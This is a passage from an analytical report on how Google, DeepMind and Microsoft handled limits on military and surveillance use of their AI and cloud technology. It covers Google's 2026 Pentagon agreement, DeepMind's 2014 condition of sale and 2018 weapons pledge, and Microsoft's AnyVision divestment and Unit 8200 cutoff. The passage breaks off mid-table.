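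The quoted language mentions both surveillance and autonomous weapons, though weakly, so the first reports were wrong on at least that point. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, relying on The Information's single source, described an agreement with no exceptions for either. By September 2026 the government had released OpenAI's contract for classified networks to The Intercept, but not Google's, so outsiders could not check how the quoted passages fit with the rest of Google's contract.

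### The letter from 600 employees

The letter to Pichai became public on April 27, the day Google reportedly signed the contract. It asked him to refuse all classified work, a broader demand than a ban on weapons. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one of the organizers said, according to The Peninsula's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google can't see what users ask its models on a network cut off from the internet, or what they do with the answers. The signers concluded that turning down the work was the only way to be sure Google had no part in any harm.

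Reports put the number of signatures at 560, 580 or more than 600, probably because people were still signing. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Two-thirds of the signers gave their names, and the rest stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the total had reached about 1,000 by early May.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had begun lobbying against a deal in February, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. In a day or two, Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that Google could offer instead. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, and it went no further. Senior managers had insisted that Google would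 not sign a deal.

Google never announced the agreement to its staff. Turner wrote in Transformer that he learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. The closest Google came to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, supported a "consensus" on lawful use of AI but didn't mention a deal.

A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Several other employees, some at DeepMind, have also publicly blamed the agreement for their resignations, but Google has kept the contract.

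### The drone swarm contest

On February 11, 2026, Google told the government that it was dropping out of a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for technology that would let a commander direct a swarm of autonomous drones by voice. The software would turn spoken words such as "left" into digital instructions for the drones. Google had submitted its proposal a few weeks earlier, and the Pentagon had chosen it as one of those to go forward.

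Google dropped out of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official explanation was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson added that the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Ethical concerns and a lack of resources could both have contributed, but the published accounts don't reveal what the review recommended.

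If the review did decide the matter, Google still has some kind of limit, even though it has dropped its written ban on weapons. The limit seems to apply to what Google builds, not to how customers use its products. A voice control system for drone swarms would have been custom work for a weapon-like product, while Gemini is a general tool the Pentagon can use for many tasks. Google's 2025 announcement supports this reading, since the company said it would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology.

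Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal to the swarm contest during its dispute with Hegseth. Anthropic was apparently willing to build technology for drones if its contracts prohibited certain uses. Google declined to build drone technology, then accepted a contract in which no one has been able to identify enforceable limits on use.

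Google's approach is easier for the company to follow, because it always knows what it is building but often can't know what a customer does on a classified network. But the approach protects the public less, because the Pentagon could try using Gemini for a task very similar to the one Google turned down, and Google would have no veto. Google has also never published the limit as a rule, so it could enter the next contest without having to explain a change of policy.

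### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

One common explanation is that tech workers have lost their bargaining power. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff across the industry, and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. The smaller number of signatures fits this account, as does the fact that a third of the signers were afraid to give their names after the Nimbus firings showed them they could lose their jobs.

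The labor market explains less about the people who build Gemini, who had plenty of other offers. Several top researchers, including one of Gemini's leaders, left for competing laboratories in 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner reasoned that Google could ignore losing a hundred ordinary engineers, but not ten stars. He focused on Dean, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but, as far as Turner could tell, did not try to stop Google's own deal by threatening to leave. Dean left in August to found a start-up and has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon. The most valuable employees may therefore have had more leverage than anyone had in 2018, but we don't know what would have happened if they had used it together.

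Rivals' contracts also made signing less damaging to Google's reputation. Google already had competitors for military work in 2018, when Amazon and Microsoft dominated government cloud computing and Palantir was ready to take over Maven. By April 2026, though, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "any lawful use" terms, so Google could describe its position as a consensus. OpenAI had also faced the worst of the public anger, including a customer boycott, and Altman had apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Google followed two months later and attracted much less attention.

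The clearest difference between 2018 and 2026 is government pressure. Google let Maven lapse without any reported penalty and could still bid for JEDI. In 2026, the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the same terms, and Hegseth had initially ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. A similar order against Google would have threatened its cloud sales to other Pentagon contractors as well as its own contracts.

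Pressure doesn't fully explain Google's return to military AI. Google removed its weapons clause a year before the ultimatum to Anthropic. In a February 26 message to colleagues, before Hegseth carried out his threat, Turner cited press reports that Google had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" for unclassified military work. Google was also in a stronger position than Anthropic, because the Pentagon's AI portal depended on Gemini and had no replacement from OpenAI or xAI until August. If fear of blacklisting had been the only reason, Google could at least have held out for terms as good as OpenAI's. No Google executive has publicly said that the threat was the deciding factor.

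The bigger change was probably in Google's own plans. Maven was a small contract in a business where Google had little to lose, and the company could give it up by not renewing it. In 2026, employees were asking Google to stop expanding a business it had spent years building, which included a share of a $9 billion cloud program and more than a million military users. The protesters also had much less time. In 2018 they had nearly three months between the first news reports and Greene's decision, and nine more before the contract ended. In 2026 the big letter came out on the day of the signing, after managers had spent weeks telling worried staff that Google wouldn't sign.

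## DeepMind's ban on military use, 2014 to 2026

When DeepMind's founders sold their London AI laboratory to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that its technology would not be put to military use. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, the family of AI models that the laboratory now builds, for classified work. DeepMind researchers who opposed that agreement could cite the 2014 promise, which was made four years before Google's AI principles.

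DeepMind had no military business when Google bought it, whereas Boston Dynamics had military contracts for Google to finish and iRobot had a military unit to sell. DeepMind's founders were trying to control how Google would use their future research.

### The condition of sale

The text of the condition isn't public, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. He has said that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes", according to Turner (2026) in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

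Journalists have worded the promise slightly differently. TIME wrote in 2024 that it covered "military or surveillance purposes". *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), an interview in the same magazine a year later, uses the phrase "military or weapons purposes". The differences would matter for a sale to a civilian spy agency or a police force, but hardly for a sale to an army, because all three versions rule out military use in general.

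That makes the condition much broader than Google's 2018 principles, which left room for argument about whether Project Maven counted as weapons work. Hassabis's wording would clearly have covered Maven if the software had come from DeepMind. Read literally, it would even have stopped an army from using a DeepMind model to schedule medical appointments.

The words "coming out of DeepMind" are harder to interpret. Google couldn't control what armies did with the research DeepMind published, so the promise presumably concerned technology that Google itself supplied. It's less clear whether the promise covered products that other Google engineers built partly from DeepMind's work. That question became important once Google started putting DeepMind's technology into its main products.

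If the condition was in the contract, the people who sold the company had the clearest right to enforce it. When Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that he had signed a contract containing this promise, Hassabis did not dispute this. But the three founders went to work for Google, so enforcing the promise would have meant suing their own employer. They would also have needed to find out what Google's customers were doing. And they could have released Google from the promise, or accepted weaker terms, without telling anyone. Suleyman later left for Microsoft, and if he still has any rights under the contract, he has not publicly tried to use them.

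If the promise was to outlast the founders' own willingness to defend it, somebody else had to have the job of checking Google's behavior.

### The safety board and Project Mario

The founders first tried a safety board, with members from outside the company, which they hoped would govern how Google used DeepMind's technology. It met once, in August 2015, according to *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) biography of Hassabis. The board could not have enforced a military ban, because it would have had to meet more than once to review a series of products and customers. Google's AI principles replaced it almost three years after the meeting, although TIME writes that this happened "soon" afterward. Google's managers interpreted the principles, and no one from outside the company had a vote.

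DeepMind's leaders also tried to change who controlled the laboratory. In talks called Project Mario, they sought a separate legal structure for DeepMind, whose board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside both. Mallaby's history may favor DeepMind's side of the talks because he had unusual access to Hassabis.

If that board had decided by simple majority, either company would have needed the votes of at least two independent members to outvote the other, including on a proposal to sell DeepMind's models to an army. The board would have fixed the main weakness of the 2014 condition, because it would have remained after the founders left and could have acted before a sale. The military ban was only part of its purpose. Hassabis expected DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person,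 and did not want one company's commercial interests to decide how people used it.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused. The allocation of board seats suggests he did so because Google would have kept supporting an expensive laboratory while six of the nine board members, none of them Google's, could keep the most valuable results out of its products. As competition in AI grew, Google wanted closer ties with DeepMind.

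Hassabis had little leverage over Google because, as Perrigo points out, building AGI takes enormous computing power that only a few large companies have. If he had resigned, he would have lost access to Google's data centers. DeepMind's bid for more autonomy failed in 2021, according to TIME.

Hassabis concluded from this that he should build trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. He told Mallaby that he had originally "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through rules that work even if the parties don't trust each other. He had also come to doubt that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis, which is reasonable because board members can be ill-informed, divided or easy to pressure. But relying on trust left the military ban dependent on his influence with Pichai and his own later views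 on military work.

### The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

DeepMind made a second promise while its founders were still seeking more independence. On July 18, 2018, six weeks after Google published its principles, DeepMind signed a public pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, organized the pledge and announced that more than 160 companies and other organizations had signed it, along with 2,400 individuals.

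Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, and Jay Yagnik, a Google vice president. Google isn't on the list of organizations that signed.

The pledge was far narrower than the condition of sale. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) noted that the pledge did not prevent DeepMind from working for the military or applying its AI to the kind of image sorting that Maven involved.

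The pledge was stronger in two other respects. It was public, whereas employees had to rely on Hassabis's account of what the contract said. Its signers also promised not to "support" autonomous weapons, which could include selling a component to someone else who builds them. The pledge had no procedure for deciding such cases and no penalty for a signer who broke it.

By then the Pentagon had its own rule, a 2012 directive that Defense One described as requiring human involvement in any decision to take a life. The directive's wording is looser and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Google's 2026 agreement also says that autonomous weapons should have "appropriate" oversight, so a weapon could satisfy both texts even if some signers of the pledge had meant to rule it out.

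### The merger and Google Cloud

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team. DeepMind had for years worked fairly independently of Google's headquarters in California. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, now had to build the models behind Google's products.

Google Cloud sold those models to outside customers. TIME reported that by 2024 Google had bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to militaries and governments, including Israel's Ministry of Defense under Project Nimbus. In April 2024, a DeepMind employee told the magazine, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more."

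The merger gives Google its best argument that it never broke the 2014 condition. Google Brain had always belonged to Google, so nobody had promised to keep its work out of military use. If people from both teams built Gemini, perhaps it isn't technology "coming out of DeepMind" in the sense the founders meant. A lawyer could argue this, and the unpublished contract might support it.

This argument is less persuasive as a defense of Google's conduct. The new laboratory kept DeepMind's name and chief executive, and the condition would have been nearly worthless if Google could cancel it by moving another team into the same department. Hassabis has not relied on this argument either. When Perrigo said that Google was selling DeepMind's technology to the American and Israeli militaries, Hassabis defended the sales without disputing whose technology it was.

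Selling through the cloud also made any ban harder to check. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company has limited insight into how government customers use its systems. Google's acceptable use policy forbids "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury", but Google may be unable to tell whether a customer is complying.

### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated May 16, 2024, objecting to Google's military contracts. They wrote that it was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". They did, however, link to TIME's report about the Israeli contract, and to other reports that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza. According to TIME, which saw a copy, the signers asked DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

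- investigate claims that militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud;
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- set up a new governance body to keep military clients from using it in future.

The signers' last request was for something like the safety board that had met once, nine years earlier. In the passages TIME quotes, they appealed to Google's AI principles and DeepMind's mission statement, and did not mention the condition of sale. Employees could quote the principles, but they had no copy of the 2014 contract and no right to enforce it. Relying on the principles weakened their case, because they had never ruled out military customers.

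Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms legally bound its cloud customers. This commitment covered what DeepMind itself would build, but did not address the main complaint, that Google Cloud was supplying DeepMind's general-purpose models to armies.

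Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the requests, four people told TIME. One signer called Google's statement about Nimbus "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". In February 2025, eight months after Ibrahim's answer, Google removed the weapons and surveillance clauses from its principles.

The size of the protest doesn't explain why it failed. About 5% of Alphabet's employees had also signed the 2018 letter against Maven, a single small contract, and Google let it lapse. To meet the DeepMind letter's second request, Google would have had to withdraw its main AI models from a whole class of cloud customers, and probably give up some of the contracts that depended on them.

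### Hassabis defends the change

In the interview TIME published in April 2025, Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied. He repeated the two reasons he had given Axios two months earlier: the world had become more dangerous for democracies, and capable AI models were now widely available. He also gave a commercial reason, that working with governments would help AI companies work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

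Hassabis distinguished widely available technology, which he called "commoditized", from custom work. He wanted to limit custom work to areas where Google was the best in the world, such as cyber defense and biosecurity, and he thought Google had a moral duty to help in those areas. He had told Axios that research might help defenses get ahead of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks.

The case for defensive work has some merit as an argument against a total ban. The 2014 condition, as Hassabis described it, would prevent an army from using DeepMind's technology to protect its hospitals from hackers, a use few opponents of autonomous weapons would object to.

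The argument that AI models are widely available anyway is weak for the best models. Hassabis conceded that open models were "maybe not quite as good" as the leading commercial ones, and the Pentagon's demand for the leading companies' models suggests it saw a difference. His examples of custom work were also defensive, while the 2026 agreement lets the Pentagon use a general model for any lawful purpose. Even if Google declines to build custom weapons, the Pentagon can use that model for more than cyber defense and biosecurity.

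Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental test had always been whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". This is partly right, because the 2018 principles allowed Google to proceed with potentially harmful technology if it passed that test. But the weapons clause that Google deleted in 2025 was separate and made no exception for projects whose benefits outweighed the risks.

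When Perrigo asked about the 2014 contract, Hassabis answered by talking about Google's principles. He seems to have thought that the later policy had replaced the earlier promise. He may be entitled to that view, since he was one of the people Google made the promise to, but he did not say whether he and the other founders had ever formally released Google from it.

### Turner's case that Google broke its promise

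Alex Turner left DeepMind on June 9, 2026, after months of trying to prevent the Pentagon agreement. He argues that Hassabis can't announce the removal of the weapons and surveillance clauses and then say the principles haven't changed. He thinks the point of a principle is to commit to it in advance, so that people can't later talk themselves out of it because the benefits look large. A rule that requires managers to weigh each case leaves that decision open.

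Turner concludes that DeepMind broke its founding promise and probably the 2018 pledge as well. The first charge is easier to support. If Hassabis described the condition accurately, selling DeepMind's technology to a defense ministry is military use, whatever the ministry does with it. Turner and Hassabis largely agree on what happened but disagree about whether changes in the world justified it.

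The charge about the pledge depends on how broadly "support" is read. Turner reasons that the Pentagon wants AI for autonomous weapons, and that Google is giving it capable AI after signing away the power to restrict its use. Staying to improve Gemini would therefore support the development of such weapons, even if nobody at Google builds one. A signer could answer that the agreement doesn't require Google to make a weapon, that it discourages autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and that nobody has shown publicly that Gemini runs one. By Turner's reasoning, a company that sells the Pentagon ordinary computer chips might also be supporting autonomous weapons. Gemini comes closer to support than chips do, because it can interpret images and make recommendations itself, but the pledge doesn't specify how direct support must be to count.

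Turner sees three honest options for people who signed the pledge: explain how staying is consistent with it, explain why they no longer hold it, or quit. Hassabis has partly done the first. He told Axios after the 2025 revision that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but he was explaining Google's new principles, more than a year before the "any lawful purpose" agreement.

Turner is most critical of the idea that Hassabis could do more good by having a say in the decisions. He points out that Hassabis was there for every one of these contracts, and that the 2026 agreement contained no binding concession to the employees' concerns. Turner admits that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. Outsiders can't see what Hassabis argued in private or what the Pentagon first asked for, so the final terms are limited evidence of how hard he tried. They are better evidence of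 whether trust between executives could replace an independent board. If it was meant to, the Pentagon agreement was an obvious occasion for it to produce an enforceable limit.

Turner proposed that Google create a smaller version of what Project Mario had failed to get. A seven-member review body, appointed by Google's chief scientist and including two members from Google Cloud, would have advised on sensitive contracts. It could have delayed a contract by up to ten days but could not have vetoed one. If managers overrode its advice, the company's AI employees would have learned of it in a yearly report.

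Turner also looked for help outside the company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had signed the 2018 pledge and spent more than a decade campaigning against autonomous weapons. At a conference in Paris in February 2026, Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket". According to Turner, Russell agreed to push the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he chaired, to issue a statement, and promised a poll of its members. The association held no poll and issued no statement. Neither Russell nor the association was responsible for enforcing the pledge, but their silence left its signers at Google under little public pressure from the people most likely to hold them to it.

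### A union vote and several departures

Employees had some effect on the Pentagon before Google signed. In March 2026, 18 people at Google DeepMind signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. *The New York Times* reported that some officials became more doubtful about relying on Google as a result, because they remembered Maven and feared the company might pull out again. The doubts did not last long enough to prevent the agreement.

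DeepMind staff also held a union vote in 2026, and it did not change the agreement either. Unlike the 2024 letter and Turner's petition, a union would give employees an organization that continues if any one campaigner resigns. But in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, a union recognized through the statutory procedure gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, not over which customers the employer serves.

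Turner did not leave for a job at another AI company, which makes his explanation more credible than that of someone leaving for a higher salary. When he published his account, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security who did not work at DeepMind. Resigning was the only way an individual could keep to the 2018 pledge without anyone's permission, but it did not keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

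Jeff Dean, who had signed the pledge, left Google in August to found a start-up, more than three months after the company signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Turner had lunch with him in March in the hope that he would threaten to resign. The final agreement had no binding limits, so Turner guesses that he never did. No public statement connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon. Turner praised him for honoring the pledge, whatever his reasons, but Dean may have left mainly to start a company, in which case his departure doesn't show that the pledge influenced him.

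### When the ban stopped binding

The condition of sale and the 2018 pledge do differently on the four tests of whether a restriction held.

| Test | 2014 condition of sale | 2018 pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the text stay in force? | Unknown. Hassabis spoke in 2025 of having "updated things" | Yes. DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg remain on the published list |
| Did the company follow it? | No, if Hassabis described it accurately | Disputed. It depends on whether selling a general model counts as support |
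| Did it survive a change of owner or leadership? | Google has owned DeepMind throughout, but the ban did not survive the merger with Google Brain in practice | On paper, yes |
| Did a breach have consequences? | None for Google that are publicly known | None for DeepMind. Some employees resigned |

The ban no longer restricted Google in practice by April 2024, when TIME revealed the company's contract with Israel's defense ministry. It probably lost its effect soon after the 2023 merger, when DeepMind's work became part of the products Google Cloud sold to everyone. Google may have breached the ban earlier, because it was already selling cloud services to governments and nobody outside the company was checking which services included DeepMind's technology.

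DeepMind's ban therefore ended before Google revised its principles in February 2025, the date Turner emphasizes. Those principles covered all of Google and had always allowed sales to armed forces. The revision removed a limit on weapons, but DeepMind's broader promise against all military use had already failed. The Pentagon agreement of 2026 extended a practice that was at least two years old to classified networks.

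Google's refusal of Project Mario may have mattered more than any of these dates, because it left only the founders to enforce the ban. After that, Google did not have to repeal it. Google's own business depended on DeepMind's models, its cloud division sold them to military customers, and the only founder still running the laboratory had come to believe that working with governments was right.

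## Microsoft sells its stake in AnyVision and cuts off an Israeli military unit, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has twice responded to reports that its money or technology was helping the Israeli military watch Palestinians. In 2020 it sold its stake in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, even though an audit had found no breach of Microsoft's rules. In September 2025 it disabled some of the cloud and AI services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using, after finding evidence that supported reports of mass surveillance.

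Unlike DeepMind's founders, Microsoft never tried to keep its technology away from every army. It was already developing a headset for the US Army when it invested in AnyVision. The rule it applied in both Israeli cases covered only the mass surveillance of civilians.

### A minority stake with conditions

AnyVision started in 2015 and sold software that let ordinary cameras recognize faces, bodies and objects. Customers could use it to watch a public place, control entry to a building or check who was holding a phone. In June 2019 the company announced that it had raised $74 million from investors including M12, Microsoft's venture capital fund. Biometric Update's *AnyVision closes $74 million funding round* lists DFJ Growth, Bosch and Qualcomm Ventures among the others. M12 supplied only part of the money, although Windows Central's *Microsoft hires former US Attorney General to audit AnyVision's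 use* credits it with the full amount.

Microsoft attached ethical conditions to its investment in AnyVision. AnyVision had a press release ready in May, but its founders held it back for a few weeks while they brought the company's policies into line with Microsoft's standards, according to The Star's *Surveillance startup wins Microsoft backing as a ‘tool for good’* (2019). M12's *Response from Microsoft* (2019) confirms that AnyVision agreed to follow Microsoft's facial recognition principles as part of the investment. In DeepMind's case, the sellers had demanded a promise from the buyer.

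### Reports from the West Bank

In August 2019, Forbes reported that AnyVision was supplying facial recognition for surveillance inside the West Bank. It also reported that the company sold to agencies in Hong Kong and Russia, according to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial recognition deployment controversy pulls in Microsoft*. NBC News and the Israeli business publication TheMarker made similar claims about the West Bank. AnyVision disputed the accuracy of the October reports.

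The press described two uses of AnyVision's technology. PBS reported that the Israeli military had installed face scanners at the crossings where Palestinians enter Israel from the West Bank. The more damaging claim was that AnyVision also powered a secret system "deep inside the West Bank". Unlike scanners at a known checkpoint, hidden cameras can follow people who don't know they are being watched.

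### The Holder audit

In October 2019 Microsoft asked Eric Holder, a former US attorney general then at the law firm Covington & Burling, to find out whether AnyVision had broken its promise. Biometric Update reported that his team of former federal prosecutors would review documents and interview AnyVision employees and others. Microsoft said it would end the relationship if AnyVision had violated the principles.

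The two companies announced the result on March 27, 2020. According to M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020), the available evidence showed that AnyVision's technology "has not previously and does not currently power" the alleged mass surveillance program in the West Bank. Covington therefore "could not substantiate a breach" of the pledge AnyVision had made as a Microsoft portfolio company.

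The audit did confirm that the technology was in use at border crossings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision*. Covington evidently did not count that as mass surveillance, although Palestinians who need to cross have little choice about being scanned. The auditors and critics of the checkpoints could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether AnyVision had behaved acceptably.

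Covington's finding about the secret program is clear, but it depends on the evidence the firm could get. As a private law firm, Covington could question AnyVision, which wanted to keep Microsoft as an investor, but it had no power to make the Israeli army open its surveillance systems to inspection.

### Why Microsoft sold anyway

Microsoft had threatened to sell its stake if the audit found a breach. The audit found none, but Microsoft sold anyway. In the joint statement, it said the audit had underlined how hard it is to be a minority investor in a company that sells sensitive technology, since such stakes generally did not give Microsoft the oversight or control it had over its own technology. It ended all minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition and said it would focus on commercial relationships instead.

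This explanation is believable because a minority shareholder can't normally choose a company's customers or inspect its contracts at will. Microsoft needed an outside law firm and about five months to learn how one small company's product was being used. Reputation probably mattered too, since Microsoft would also have had to answer for AnyVision's next controversial customer. The accounts of the sale don't mention pressure from Microsoft's staff.

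The sale may also have ended the only restriction Microsoft had obtained, because AnyVision had made its pledge as a portfolio company. AnyVision later renamed itself Oosto. Its website still has the audit statement, labeled an *Ethics Update*, and now also has a notice that "Oosto is now Metropolis".

### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

Microsoft's next dispute over the surveillance of Palestinians involved a customer, although the company had said that customer relationships would give it more control. The customer was Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, which is roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In November 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform.

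The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call revealed the project in a joint investigation on August 6, 2025. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, while Azure let it store the calls of millions. Its staff talked of "a million calls an hour".

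By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The Guardian later put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

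Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' calls. It described its work with the unit as cybersecurity and said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was storing or processing its data, but Microsoft's own findings soon contradicted this. One intelligence source thought staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary must have guessed the purpose, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

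### Microsoft's two reviews

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft (2025) conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in government clouds supplied by other companies.

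Nine days after the Guardian investigation appeared, Microsoft opened a second review and hired Covington & Burling, the firm that had audited AnyVision. Microsoft and Covington examined the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. On September 25 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

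In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked The Guardian and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Those commitments explain only part of the first review's failure, because the second review found evidence in Microsoft's own records without opening the customer's files.

Some employees may not have told the first reviewers what they knew. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior managers worried that staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters. The inquiry looked at employees in Tel Aviv who felt torn between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military after the Hamas-led attacks of October 7, 2023. Several managers of projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

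### What Microsoft cut and what it kept

Microsoft's standard terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith did not say outright in his memo that the unit had broken this rule, but Microsoft said in a later statement, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, that some of the ministry's use "violated our terms of service".

Microsoft disabled some subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept its relationship with the ministry and the wider military. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry still gets software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI tools such as language translation, and Microsoft continues to help protect Israel against cyberattacks.

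Even so, the cutoff is rare public evidence of a supplier enforcing its terms against a military customer. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) says it was perhaps the first time since the Gaza war began that a major US technology company had withdrawn any product from the Israeli army. Boston Dynamics, by comparison, has never publicly disabled a robot because a customer broke its ban on weapons.

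Microsoft was able to act partly because it had lost the Project Nimbus contract to Amazon and Google. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Amazon and Google's agreements are believed to make it hard for them to cancel services unilaterally. Microsoft had no such agreement, so its ordinary terms applied.

### Protests, dismissals and the press

No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, campaigned for Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, a Microsoft engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. In August, workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and protesters entered Smith's office.

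Microsoft fired two employees after the protest in Smith's office, according to Globes. The New Arab reports that a dozen employees were "fired or arrested" after protests over the war. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the second covers more protests and includes arrests.

IHRB argues that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism and the legal review, not because of criticism or whistle-blowing by staff. The dates support much of this. Microsoft responded to its employees' earlier complaints with the May review, which changed nothing, whereas it cut off the unit seven weeks after the Guardian investigation. But the reporters relied on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft. Employees who talked to journalists may have achieved more than those who protested openly, and they ran less risk of being identified.

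Investors and European law added to the pressure. In July 2025, 60 investors holding $80 million in Microsoft shares asked the company to review how it dealt with customers who misuse its AI. That is a tiny share of Microsoft, so the request mattered mainly as publicity. The legal risk was more serious because much of the data was in the Netherlands. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting such services. Microsoft has not said publicly that this influenced its decision.

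### Departures and new rules in 2026

The investigation extended to Microsoft's Israeli management in 2026. In May the company announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, was leaving. The National (2026) reported that Microsoft praised the subsidiary's growth under him. According to Globes, however, Microsoft had sent investigators to Israel and found further use by the defense ministry that the company believed broke its terms. Several managers responsible for governance also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli business.

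On June 4 Microsoft published its final report, which left Covington's findings unchanged and did not mention the departures. The company promised to improve its checks before signing national security contracts and to review such work periodically as circumstances change. It promised employees more guidance, and they can now anonymously report concerns about how its technology is used. Microsoft said it would also reexamine how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This addresses a weakness, since a clearance may prevent an engineer from telling headquarters what a customer is doing.

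None of these measures lets Microsoft look at what a customer stores. The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military data, so Microsoft will still depend on billing records, its own staff and outside reporters. IPJC (2026) similarly criticizes Microsoft in a shareholder proposal because The Guardian, rather than the company's own human rights checks, found the misuse.

The protests continued. In July, ynet (2026) reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200. In August, organizers of the Redmond encampment were still demanding that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

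### Did the military lose the capability?

Selling shares and suspending a customer are very different remedies, but neither is known to have stopped the surveillance that people objected to.

| | AnyVision, 2020 | Unit 8200, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
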